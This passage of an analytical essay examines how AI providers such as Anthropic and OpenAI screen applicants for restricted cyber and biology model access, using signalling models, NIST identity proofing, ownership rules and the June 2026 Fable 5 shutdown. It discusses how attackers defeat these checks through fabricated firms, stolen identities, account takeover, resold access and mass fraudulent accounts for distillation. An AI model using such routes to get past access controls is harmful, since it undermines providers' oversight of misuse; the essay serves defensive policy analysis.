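The receiver can also reduce what people gain by faking. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers a contract that shares risk between two parties, one of whom has an uncertain income and can falsify it at a cost. The best contract that leads to no falsification ignores differences between low reported incomes and responds less than one for one to differences between higher ones. It matches the person's true income less closely, but leaves them less to gain from a false report. The paper also finds that the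 best contract overall may tolerate some falsification, because preventing all of it can cost too much.

The effect is stronger when people differ in their ability to fake and the receiver can't see who is good at it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, distinguish an agent's natural action (what he would do if nobody were judging him) from his gaming ability (how easily he can do more than that). As the stakes rise, his behaviour reveals more about his gaming ability and less about his natural action. For example, a public record of security work is good evidence while people build it for its own sake, but once it helps applicants get access to a restricted model, some people will build one to get in.

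Their later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), expresses this in a short formula. Suppose a provider scores each applicant's record and gives the score a weight β in deciding how much access to grant. The score it sees is

x = η + mβγ

where η is the score the applicant would have had anyway, γ is his gaming ability, and m measures how easily applicants in general can manipulate the score. The term β appears because applicants pad their records more when more depends on them.

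Suppose m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in η is then 1/(1 + β²), which falls from 80% when the weight β is 0.5 to 50% when it is 1. If the provider wants the access it grants to match η, a weight of 1 gives the same average squared error as ignoring the scores.

A provider that kept revising the weight to fit its latest data would settle at about 0.68. The error is smallest at a lower weight, about 0.59, where it is about 9% less than at 0.68. This lower weight is hard to keep to because applicants pad less under it, which makes the scores more reliable, and the data then seem to justify a weight of 0.74. If the provider raises the weight, applicants start padding again. Frankel and Kartik therefore advise a decision-maker to commit in advance to give such data less weight than will seem right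 afterwards.

This advice does not apply to every kind of evidence. Frankel and Kartik point out that in Spence's model, where the signal is always easier for the better type to send, agents can manipulate the data without any loss of information. Information is lost when agents differ in their ability to game the signal and those differences are hidden. A provider should therefore rely less on evidence that some applicants can easily pad, but can rely fully on evidence that is always harder for malicious applicants to produce than for legitimate ones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) develops a method for giving manipulable information less weight in automated decisions.

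Frankel and Kartik also found that people's actions can become less informative to existing observers when more observers can see them. If OpenAI and Anthropic both reward the same kind of public record, an attacker who fakes one gets two chances at access. Each company's reliance on the record could then make it worse evidence for the other.

The provider's final decision is usually closer to yes or no. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) analyses this case using the example of a regulator who approves cars and a manufacturer who can rig the emissions test. The best test sets a higher pass mark than the regulator needs. A manufacturer whose car complies but misses the pass mark will rig the result by a small amount. The regulator expects and accepts this because the car deserves approval. A manufacturer whose car doesn't comply has to rig the result by more,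 which is expensive. If the expense doesn't deter him, the test must also approve some non-compliant cars at random, so that their makers have less to gain from cheating.

In this model, the result depends on how the cost of faking compares with the value of approval. Fabricating a firm costs the opportunist three times what access is worth to him, so a test can exclude him. It costs the gang only 6% of what access is worth to them. To remove the gang's incentive to fake, the provider would have to approve them 94% of the time when they presented themselves truthfully, which would defeat the purpose of screening. If faking were free, a test would be informative only if it could detect the falsification.

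### Costs that fall only on misuse

A firm loses the $500 it spends on documents whether or not it ever misuses the model. With accountability, a traceable user instead agrees to a penalty that applies only if the provider concludes that he has misused his access, so an honest user's expected penalty is very small.

Suppose the opportunist is a real penetration tester who applies under his own name. His documents are genuine and cost him only $500, so they don't keep him out. If he misused the model, he would have a 20% chance of being caught and losing $60,000 in clients and legal costs, an expected penalty of $12,000. That is more than the $10,000 that access is worth to him, so he doesn't apply. An honest tester with a one-in-1,000 risk of being falsely accused and losing the same amount has an expected penalty of $60. The opportunist's expected penalty is 200 times larger, and the honest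 tester hasn't had to provide another document. The size of this difference depends on how often the provider inspects and how reliably it avoids accusing honest users.

Traceability also burdens honest users, who have to let the provider keep records of confidential work. Anthropic already requires most participants to allow this. Wybitul suggests that providers log and audit use with privacy-preserving systems such as Clio, which would reduce the burden on honest users without reducing the risk to malicious ones.

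No one seems to have published a formal signalling model of applicants for AI access. The closest recent work, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), adapts signalling games from the study of war to a country that is developing powerful AI and wants to convince a rival that it won't use its advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. Only the country knows whether it would do so, much as only an applicant knows whether he would misuse a model. The credible signals the paper analyses include sunk costs, which the country incurs whatever it does later, and tying hands, where it bears a cost only if it breaks its word. In an access programme, documents are a sunk cost and accountability ties the applicant's hands. The comparison is limited because a provider can cut off a user who breaks his word, while a country may have no such power over a rival with a decisive advantage.

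Practical proposals already rely on accountability without modelling it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow anonymous use of deliberately limited systems, but require proof of identity, full logs and contractual responsibility for frontier ones. This makes sense in signalling terms, because the more an applicant could gain by lying, the larger the expected penalty needs to be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, draws on how companies that make DNA to order screen their customers. US guidance recommends that these companies check whether a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. Scientists acquire that standing through their ordinary work, so they can demonstrate it with little extra effort, and they can lose it if they abuse it.

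Evidence of that kind can still be hard to produce for honest people whom the usual institutions don't serve. Wybitul warns that certificates available only in some countries could exclude legitimate researchers elsewhere, and recommends that providers approve such people manually until a local equivalent exists. In Spence's terms, showing the evidence would cost these honest applicants more than access is worth to them. The provider would wrongly conclude from their absence that few honest people there wanted access.

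### Rich attackers and stolen identities

These costs may mostly deter the people who would do the least harm. The example partly confirms this, since having to fabricate a firm keeps out eight opportunists but prevents only 8% of the harm. With a 20% chance of being traced, the gang would stay away only if it feared a loss of at least $2.5 million. An operator who works for a foreign government may fear no loss at all, because his own state won't prosecute him. Frankel and Kartik's theory also supports this concern. In their slides, *Improving Information*, gaming ability includes skill, private gain and willingness to cheat. A well-funded attacker has plenty of all three, so he may have a better-looking file than many honest applicants.

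The objection also gets stronger as models improve and access becomes worth more. If a new release makes access worth $40,000 to the opportunist instead of $10,000, fabricating a firm for $30,000 becomes worthwhile for him too, and the same evidence no longer separates him from the real firm.

As with marginal harm, however, the value of access depends on the attacker's next best option, and a rich attacker has many options. If the gang could make $480,000 with an open-weight model, restricted access would be worth only another $20,000 to it, and it wouldn't spend $30,000 on a false firm. Wealth alone therefore doesn't make an attacker willing to pay. Evidence fails to deter only those attackers for whom the restricted model makes a large difference.

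A provider can also make an attacker pay more than once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that identity checks make repeated attempts harder, because a user who loses access for misuse must pass the checks again. It does not measure the effect, but the gang example shows how it could work. Suppose the gang's $500,000 comes in evenly over 50 weeks, or $10,000 a week, and the provider ends its access after two weeks. Each identity then earns the gang $20,000. Fabricating a new firm for $30,000 each time would lose money, so the gang stays out, although one $30,000 firm would have been worth it for 50 weeks of access.

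At $2,000 per borrowed identity, the gang would continue unless the provider cut it off within about a day and a half. Revocation is also useless if most of the $500,000 comes from a single exploit that the gang obtains on its first day. Revocation works best against attackers who need the model for a long campaign.

Identity thieves are therefore a more serious problem than attackers who are merely rich. A thief doesn't have to fabricate a record, and he escapes accountability because the provider will trace any misuse to the victim. The victim may lose access and clients over an attack he knew nothing about. Asking for more paperwork burdens the real firm but hardly hinders a thief who already has its files. The provider needs evidence that only the real firm can give, such as answering a call to the phone number it has published for years.

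## Checking who the applicant is

To stop identity thieves, the provider has to find out whether the evidence belongs to the person who sends it. Identity checks can support the claims that an applicant exists, controls the account, and is the one using it. Each claim can be true without the others. A stolen passport names someone who exists, but the thief controls the account he opens with it. A penetration tester who lends a friend his login still controls the account, but the friend is using it.

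### The document and the face

NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term identity proofing for linking an online user to a real person. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) says the checker has to match the claimed identity to one unique person, confirm that the documents are genuine and the details accurate, and confirm that both belong to the applicant. NIST wrote the guidelines mainly for federal agencies, but any company may use them.

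NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. At level 1 (IAL1), one document is enough, even a fair one if it has a portrait or the checker can validate it digitally. Applicants can prove the document is theirs by returning a code sent to an address associated with it, and comparing faces is optional. Level 2 requires one superior document, two strong ones, or a strong and a fair one, and remote applicants must prove that each document is theirs. Level 3 requires a supervised session on site.

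OpenAI and Anthropic each ask individuals for one physical government photo ID and may ask for a selfie. That probably amounts to level 1 evidence under NIST's rules. Even an electronic passport counts as superior evidence only if the checker verifies its contents cryptographically, so a photo of the passport's photo page counts as strong at most, and a single strong document falls short of level 2. To reach level 2, a provider could read the passport's chip or ask for a second document. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* rules out mobile driving licences and digital ID cards, although NIST has a separate pathway for digital evidence. OpenAI also uses know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

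A genuine ID shows that a state issued a document to someone of that name, but not that the person submitting it is that person. An honest applicant with a current passport can submit it in a few minutes. If his only ID has expired or comes from a country that OpenAI does not support, he can't pass until he gets one that OpenAI accepts.

The selfie connects the document to the applicant. Software or a member of staff compares his face with the portrait on the document, and the checker must also confirm that the camera is filming a live person rather than a picture. A match shows that the document's owner took part in the application, but he may still be acting for someone else, and the match doesn't show who will log in next month. The selfie takes him another minute and creates a record of his face, which some honest people will not want to give. NIST lets services offer these people other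 routes, such as a confirmation code sent by post.

NIST also requires the checker to notify the person at a validated address once identity proofing succeeds. A provider that copied this rule could warn victims of identity theft early that someone had applied in their name.

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a user who loses access cannot verify a second account under his own name.

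### Nationality and the June 2026 shutdown

An ID check establishes only the facts it was designed to establish, and in June 2026 Anthropic suddenly needed to establish another, its users' nationality. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, it received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that other available models could find the same flaws.

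Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to their home country, known as a deemed export. A French engineer in Boston was therefore barred just as one in Paris was, so blocking foreign internet connections would not have been enough. Checking photo IDs would not have been enough either, because a driving licence usually doesn't state its holder's citizenship.

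Many people also use a model through another company's software. The provider may know which company sent a request but not which employee made it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that controls may have to cover the internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the model.

Anthropic had added a clause on ID checks to its privacy policy earlier that month, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* described the change as unlikely to bring the model back. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it shut off both models for everyone.

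This was an example of pooling, because Anthropic couldn't tell US citizens and foreign nationals apart and had to treat them alike, although neither group was imitating the other the way an attacker imitates a defender. The rejection threshold would not have solved this, because it allows some mistakes and the directive allowed none. If a million foreign nationals used the models, an improvised check that wrongly passed 1% of them would have left 10,000 with access.

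On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, a much shorter list to check. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes this to new safeguards, and Anthropic says its new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with the reported technique. So the shutdown ended because Anthropic changed what the model would do for everybody, without sorting its users by nationality.

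### The company, its domain and its cloud account

NIST's guidelines cover only individuals, so they define no assurance level for firms. OpenAI asks for an organisation's legal name and address, and sometimes its registration or tax number. It may check these against official records and ask for proof that the person submitting them has authority to do so.

A match in a company registry shows that the company exists. But the company may do no business, and because many registries are public, an impostor can copy a real company's entry. An established firm can easily look up its registration number, but an informal group of researchers may not have one. Anthropic asks smaller testing firms that want Red Team Access for a registration at least one year old, which stops impostors from using newly registered companies.

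An email address at the company's domain links the applicant to the company, which a registration number cannot do. It shows that whoever runs the domain gave the applicant a mailbox, but an intern may have one too, so it doesn't show that the applicant speaks for the firm. Anthropic partly addresses this by accepting an organisation's application only from an owner or administrator of its Claude account. The provider still has to establish that the domain belongs to the registered company and not to another with a similar name. The check takes almost no effort for a firm with a domain, and Anthropic asks for a company email address only where the organisation has one.

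Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft link their cloud account before they apply. Anthropic's portal gives them a command to run, which verifies that they administer the account. A thief who has only the company's documents cannot do this. However, anyone can open a cloud account, so controlling one is weak evidence of who the applicant is unless the provider can connect the account to the company. The step takes an administrator a few minutes, or longer in a large firm where the security team has to ask another department to do it.

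These checks work best together because they establish different things. The registry shows that the company exists, the email address connects the applicant to it, and the command shows that the applicant controls its systems. But their errors can be correlated, as with the two-stage review. An intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may control both the company's email and its cloud services, and the registry entry will still be genuine.

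### Who owns the applicant

A company can pass all of these checks honestly and still belong to a parent company that the provider would have rejected. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies it accuses of links to the Chinese military. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, both suppliers confirmed the sales, which were legal. The subsidiaries were properly registered in Singapore, so a check of their papers would have found nothing false.

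The companies disagree about whether such ownership should matter. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned firms in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It told the newspaper, "We don’t think nationality alone should decide access." Anthropic is stricter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic would block any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including overseas operations. Anthropic was concerned that a foreign subsidiary could obtain the technology and use it to advance military applications.

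OpenAI's approach relies on catching misuse after it starts. In June, OpenAI suspended access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Anthropic's approach applies before any misuse, but it turns away subsidiaries that would have done nothing wrong and requires ownership details that a registry entry may not contain.

Even the word "majority" needs a definition. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a testing firm in Singapore. The group can outvote everyone else at both levels, so it controls the firm. But its share of the firm's profits is only 60% of 60%, or 36%. A rule based on control would exclude the firm, while a rule that multiplied the ownership shares would admit it. The firm's eligibility can also change after approval if someone sells shares.

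Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that Anthropic acknowledged difficulty enforcing its ban. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* cites people familiar with the matter who said Chinese companies had obtained access through cloud providers and overseas subsidiaries. When an intermediary holds the account, checking who owns the intermediary doesn't reveal who is using the model. Ownership checks also take more work for some honest applicants than for others. The sole owner of a small firm can name himself in one line, while a company owned by several investment funds may have to trace each of them.

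The US government has since begun to demand ownership checks for computing power. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which aims to stop firms from avoiding export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. As National Law Review (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or other listed countries. The exporter is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that before going ahead.

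This goes part of the way towards the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed for compute providers, but doesn't cover access to finished models. If a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group rents enough of the controlled chips, someone has to trace its ownership. But if the subsidiary only sends prompts to a frontier model, the November rule doesn't require the model's provider to ask who owns the subsidiary. The rule also removed an earlier US export control on model weights.

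### Keeping the account in the same hands

Once an applicant is approved, their account becomes worth stealing, and a thief who takes it over gets the same access without passing any of the checks. Better screening increases this risk, because attackers who can't get approved have more reason to take over an approved account.

OpenAI therefore requires individual members to log in with a physical security key. It set a deadline of 1 October 2026 for existing members, a month later than first announced. The key is a small device that stores a secret. At login, the website sends a random challenge, the device uses the secret to sign it, and the website verifies the signature without receiving the secret. The signature works only for the genuine site, so an attacker who captures one through a fake login page can't use it to log in.

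OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret cannot leave the device, and the key must send signed information about its model during registration. A passkey (the login credential that such devices hold) doesn't qualify if the user keeps it on a phone or in a password manager. Software can copy many of those passkeys to other devices, so a successful login would be weaker evidence that the same person still controls the account.

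A calculation with invented numbers shows when a key is worth requiring. Suppose a provider has approved 100,000 honest individuals, and attackers take over one account in 10,000 each year. That gives ten attackers access, the same as the number of malicious applicants in the original example, and none of them had to apply. At $1 million each, they do $10 million of harm. Keys at $50 each cost the members $5 million. If the keys prevent 90% of the takeovers, they avoid $9 million of harm, for a net gain of $4 million. They pay for themselves in the first year if attackers would otherwise take over at least six accounts.

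The key also brings a risk of being locked out. OpenAI requires two secure login methods and provides recovery keys, but recovery involves a 48-hour wait, and support staff cannot bypass it. A member who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. These rules are hard on an honest user who is careless, but they also stop an impostor from talking support staff into resetting the account.

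If a member turns off the required security setting or no longer has a qualifying key, he can lose his approval and must then verify his identity again. This is probably because OpenAI can no longer assume that the person it checked has kept control of the account. NIST applies similar reasoning when someone adds a login method in a separate session from the identity check. The service must confirm that he is the same person, either with a code or by comparing him with a biometric taken during the check.

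OpenAI onboards organisations separately, and the security setting isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts. A company can set its own login rules and cut off an employee who leaves. An independent researcher has no employer to do this, which may be why OpenAI sets the rules instead.

Anthropic puts most of its account requirements on organisations and their software. A program usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that it sends with each request. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, so it is poor evidence of who sent the request. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof at login besides the password, and requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer allows long-lived keys. It recommends giving programs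 short-lived credentials instead.

The seven-day limit reduces what a thief can gain. A key stolen at a random point in its life works for another three and a half days on average. The gang in the earlier example earned $10,000 a week, so it would earn about $5,000 from the stolen key. The limit helps much less if the gang is still inside the firm's systems and can steal the replacement too.

Red Team Access adds requirements for company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outbound network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Organisations attest to these controls, so much depends on their honesty, though they could lose access for a false attestation. Anthropic can enforce some of the rules itself. In its developer console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings, including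 those for API keys, meet the requirements.

None of this proves that a particular person is typing. A security key shows only that someone has the device, and an organisation may have dozens of approved users whom Anthropic has never checked individually. For those users, Anthropic relies on the employer's background checks and devices. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI also requires organisations to list the network addresses their requests will come from. Tying use to a place helps against an outsider with a stolen credential, but not against a dishonest employee.

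### False, borrowed and resold accounts

A determined group can open many accounts on developers' ordinary services when identity checks are light. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported a second accusation in June, against Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

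These are Anthropic's own counts, from disputes with competitors. They show why such accounts are hard to spot one at a time. The second campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. The counts don't measure how many people get into a restricted programme by cheating.

A limit of one verified account per person would hinder this kind of operation much more than it would hinder a single attacker. At an assumed $100 per false identity, 25,000 accounts would cost $2.5 million, while an attacker who needs one account would pay $100. NIST similarly says that codes sent by post deter high-volume attacks and slow attackers down, but that a relative or close associate of the victim can still intercept a code.

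A document check is most useful against an invented person. If the attacker has borrowed a real person's identity, a selfie check helps unless that person is cooperating. Neither check works against resale, where a genuine applicant passes and later lets someone else use his access. A hardware key makes sharing less convenient, because only one person can hold it at a time, but the owner can still hand it over.

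Resale is a serious weakness because restricted access may be worth far more to an attacker than to the person approved for it. Suppose an approved tester values access at $10,000, would lose it by selling it, and faces the same $12,000 expected penalty as the dishonest tester in the earlier example. If he cared only about money, he would sell for anything over $22,000. An opportunist who values access at $10,000 wouldn't pay that much, but the gang, which values it at $500,000, would, and it would spend less than the $30,000 it costs to fabricate a firm.

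Most testers would refuse at any such price, and each one the gang approached might report the gang, so finding a seller would be slow and risky. The provider can also raise the price by watching how people use their accounts. If it caught half of such sales instead of a fifth, the expected penalty would rise to $30,000. The tester would then want at least $40,000, and fabricating a firm would again be cheaper for the gang.

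## Checking what the applicant intends to do

After checking an applicant's passport, face and security key, a provider knows whom to hold responsible if he misuses the model, but not whether he plans to. Criminals and dishonest testers can pass these checks under their own names.

Since nobody can observe an intention, the provider has to judge it from other facts. It can look at how the applicant has used similar skills in the past. It can ask whether the owners of the systems he will test have agreed, because breaking into a system is usually a crime unless the owner has given permission. It can also ask clients, employers or professional bodies to vouch for him. They know him better than the provider does, and they may lose something if they are wrong. Without support of this kind, the applicant's own account of his purpose is weak evidence, because a dishonest applicant could give the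 same account.

### What Anthropic asks of red teams

Anthropic screens applicants for Defense Access, its entry tier, mainly through an identity check and their description of their security work, and it aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access also covers building exploits and breaking into systems with permission. Anthropic asks applicants for this tier for documents, which vary depending on who is applying. It aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed its reviews.

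| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| Testing firm | Any one of: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | All of: registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months |
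| In-house red team | Proof of an established security programme; the team's name, lead and size; confirmation that each test is authorised in advance; and one of: certified testers, public work, a redacted test report |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

A CVE number identifies a publicly known software flaw, and the CVE record can credit whoever found it. FIRST is an international association of security response teams. Bodies such as CREST accredit security testing firms. Individual testers can earn certificates such as the OSCP by passing an exam.

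Some of this evidence shows skill more than purpose. Testers earn the OSCP by breaking into practice machines, which a capable criminal could also do. A CVE credit is better evidence of purpose, because the finder could have sold or used the flaw, but it ended up in a public catalogue instead. However, an attacker who plans ahead can report one minor flaw and keep the serious ones secret. A client reference shows that a client trusted the firm with a real system at least once. The advantage of accreditation is that the accrediting body can withdraw it, which would cost an honest firm business.

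Anthropic can't check a red team's promise that somebody with authority over the systems will approve each test, because the tests haven't happened yet. The promise is mainly useful later, because a team that attacks a system without permission will have broken a specific commitment and can hardly claim that it misunderstood the rules.

An established firm needs only one item from its row, which makes the evidence weaker but admits more honest firms. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of honest firms and 5% of malicious ones have each of the four items, and that having one item doesn't make a firm more likely to have the others. Requiring one particular item would then give a likelihood ratio of six. If any one of the four is enough, 76% of honest firms qualify, but so do 18.5% of malicious ones, and the ratio falls to about four. Smaller firms, by contrast, must meet every requirement in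 their row, and each requirement excludes some honest firms.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, a certification directory or a page on the issuer's site. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, presumably because the applicant controls what it shows. An applicant who has no public link can upload the full, dated document. The name on the evidence has to match the applicant's, so he can't send in a stranger's certificate under his own name, though an identity thief could still apply as the stranger.

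### Stated purposes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI publishes the topics that reviewers for its cyber programme may ask about, but not a list of accepted documents. The topics include an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it wants to support, the OpenAI workspace it expects to use, and any other information reviewers need to decide whether to trust it. Buying other OpenAI services doesn't guarantee approval.

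A published list shows honest applicants what to prepare, but it also lets attackers look for the item that is easiest to fake. OpenAI's approach gives attackers less information to use, but honest applicants can't tell in advance whether their evidence will be enough, and outsiders can't easily tell whether reviewers treat similar applicants alike.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposed in 2025 that applicants submit a statement of intended use for review. Reviewers can check a detailed statement against other evidence. If a firm writes that it tests payment apps for banks, they can compare this with the services it advertises, what its clients say about it, and later how it uses the model. A vague statement such as "security research" would be consistent with almost any documents and almost any later use, so reviewers have reason to ask for details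 even when they can't verify them right away.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

Most applicants send several items, and the provider has to decide how much they prove together. It can start with the odds, meaning the number of malicious applicants for each honest one, and divide by the likelihood ratio of each item:

odds after = odds before / (L₁ × L₂)

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items are independent among honest applicants and also among malicious ones. Having one item must not make an applicant in either group more or less likely to have the other.

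This example uses invented percentages. The first check described earlier flagged about 2,000 honest applicants and 9.5 malicious ones, so the odds that a flagged applicant is malicious are about one to 210. Staff now look for two items in the flagged applicants' files.

| Evidence | Honest applicants who have it | Malicious applicants who have it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited vulnerability | 30% | 10% | 3 |
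| Client reference | 60% | 20% | 3 |

If the items are independent, their combined ratio is nine, and the odds for an applicant who has both fall to about one to 1,900. On average, 360 honest applicants and 0.19 malicious ones would have both. At B = $1,000 and H = $1 million, approving this group gains $360,000 and costs $190,000, a net gain of $170,000 for the provider. One item would not have been enough, because it lowers the odds only to one to 630 and the provider breaks even at one to 1,000.

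Now suppose both items come from the same small software company, whose owner is helping the attackers. The company published the notice that credits the applicant with finding a flaw in its product and wrote his client reference. Any attacker who can get the credit can get the reference too, so 10% of malicious applicants have both items instead of 2%. The group now contains 0.95 attackers on average, and the odds that a given member is an attacker are one to 380. Approving the group loses $590,000.

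The true combined ratio is 1.8, lower than the ratio for the credit alone, because every one of these attackers has a client reference to show and many honest testers with a credit do not. The second document should therefore have made the provider slightly more suspicious.

At B = $10,000, the provider would approve the group either way, because the honest applicants' work is worth $3.6 million. When the decision is closer, reviewers need to find out who issued each document and count two documents from the same issuer as one piece of evidence until they know more. A working link to a public record doesn't establish an independent source, since the record may repeat what one company reported. A call to a second, unrelated client would provide more evidence.

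### When silence is suspicious

Missing evidence can also be informative. In the example, 70% of honest applicants and 90% of malicious ones have no credited vulnerability, so the likelihood ratio (honest to malicious) for lacking one is about 0.8. This raises the odds that an applicant is malicious slightly, from 1:210 to about 1:160. Evidence that most honest applicants lack can therefore help those who have it without much harming the rest.

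Two economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), describe conditions under which silence is much more damaging. In both, a seller knows the quality of his goods and can prove it. He may keep quiet, but he can't forge the proof.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and proving it is free. If buyers assumed that goods without proof were average, at 50, every seller above 50 would prove his quality. The remaining unproven goods would then average 25, so every seller above 25 would prove his too. This repeats until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain from proof. Buyers should therefore assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

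Suppose every applicant is either honest or malicious. If every honest applicant had free proof of his purpose and no malicious applicant could obtain any, all the honest ones would send it, and the provider could reject everyone else without turning away an honest applicant.

The conclusion fails when some honest applicants have no proof. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, ten of them malicious, suppose that 80% of the honest applicants have proof and none of the malicious ones do. Rejecting everyone without proof prevents $10 million of harm but turns away about 20,000 honest people, whose work would be worth about $20 million at B = $1,000. The harm prevented exceeds the value lost only if more than about 90% of honest applicants have proof, or 99% at B = $10,000. The required share is higher if some attackers can forge the proof.

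Many honest applicants may fall short of such a standard. An independent researcher may have spent years quietly fixing flaws for friends and small charities. A new firm has no past clients to ask. In some countries, company registers aren't online, few testers can afford foreign certificates, and there is no accreditation body. Others have plenty of evidence but have promised clients to keep it confidential.

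Anthropic's list allows redacted reports to protect clients, accepts uploaded documents in place of public links, and has a separate row for smaller firms. But no row fits a six-month-old firm that has none of the evidence established firms can provide. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI, however many flaws they have reported, although OpenAI says some individuals may have access as an exception.

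A provider could compare the evidence each applicant gives with what an honest applicant of the same kind would have. A testing firm that can't name a single client is suspicious if it is ten years old, but not if it was founded a few months ago. An attacker would respond by claiming to be the kind of applicant expected to have the least evidence, so the provider has to check that claim too. A registration date can show that a firm is new, but it is much harder to confirm that somebody has worked alone for ten years and left no record.

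### Letting institutions vouch

When an applicant has little evidence of their own, a provider can also rely on an institution that knows them. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes this for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. It argues that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a newly designed sequence would be dangerous, so the company hosting such a tool should focus more on who is using it. The paper's three "tiers" are successive checks on every user, unlike the access tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

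- Tier I covers admission. A researcher applies through a university, hospital, company or other research institution, which confirms his identity and role and vouches for the proposed use. The host accepts endorsements only from institutions it trusts, and refuses anyone on government lists of sanctioned people and organisations or with a conviction for a biological weapons offence.
- Tier II covers results. Software compares the tool's designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a design looks concerning and the declared purpose doesn't explain it, the host can freeze it until a person has reviewed it.
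- Tier III covers behaviour over time. The host looks for patterns that don't fit the declared purpose, and people make any decision to suspend access.

Reviewers can compare what applicants produce with the purpose they declared. A researcher working on influenza vaccines would have a good reason to produce sequences resembling viral proteins, so reviewers would let her continue. If someone who said he was analysing mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, reviewers would look more closely.

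Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives federal research grants that come with oversight, and has followed the rules before. More dangerous tools would require stronger evidence. Institutions that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all their staff, and hosts would share lists of those they had excluded. The proposal has not been tested, and the paper leaves the thresholds for intervention to be worked out in practice.

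An institution could also sponsor an independent researcher, which would help some applicants who have no evidence of their own to offer, but it has little incentive to do so. Suppose a university has 500 researchers who each value access at $10,000, and all of them would lose access if an outsider it sponsored misused the model. Even if the chance of misuse is one in 10,000, sponsoring the outsider has an expected cost of $500, and the university may gain nothing from his work. Punishing only repeated failures reduces this cost, but it also gives the university less reason to vet him carefully.

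Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign that the person is a risk. This inference has the same weakness as the disclosure argument, because universities may refuse honest outsiders to avoid the trouble. A refusal is informative only if honest outsiders can usually find a sponsor.

OpenAI's life-science programmes already depend heavily on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits its mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation has to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It also has to cover third parties' losses from use that breaks the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree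 to this. Promising to cover those losses can signal good intent, because the promise is cheap for an honest organisation but expensive for one that expects misuse.

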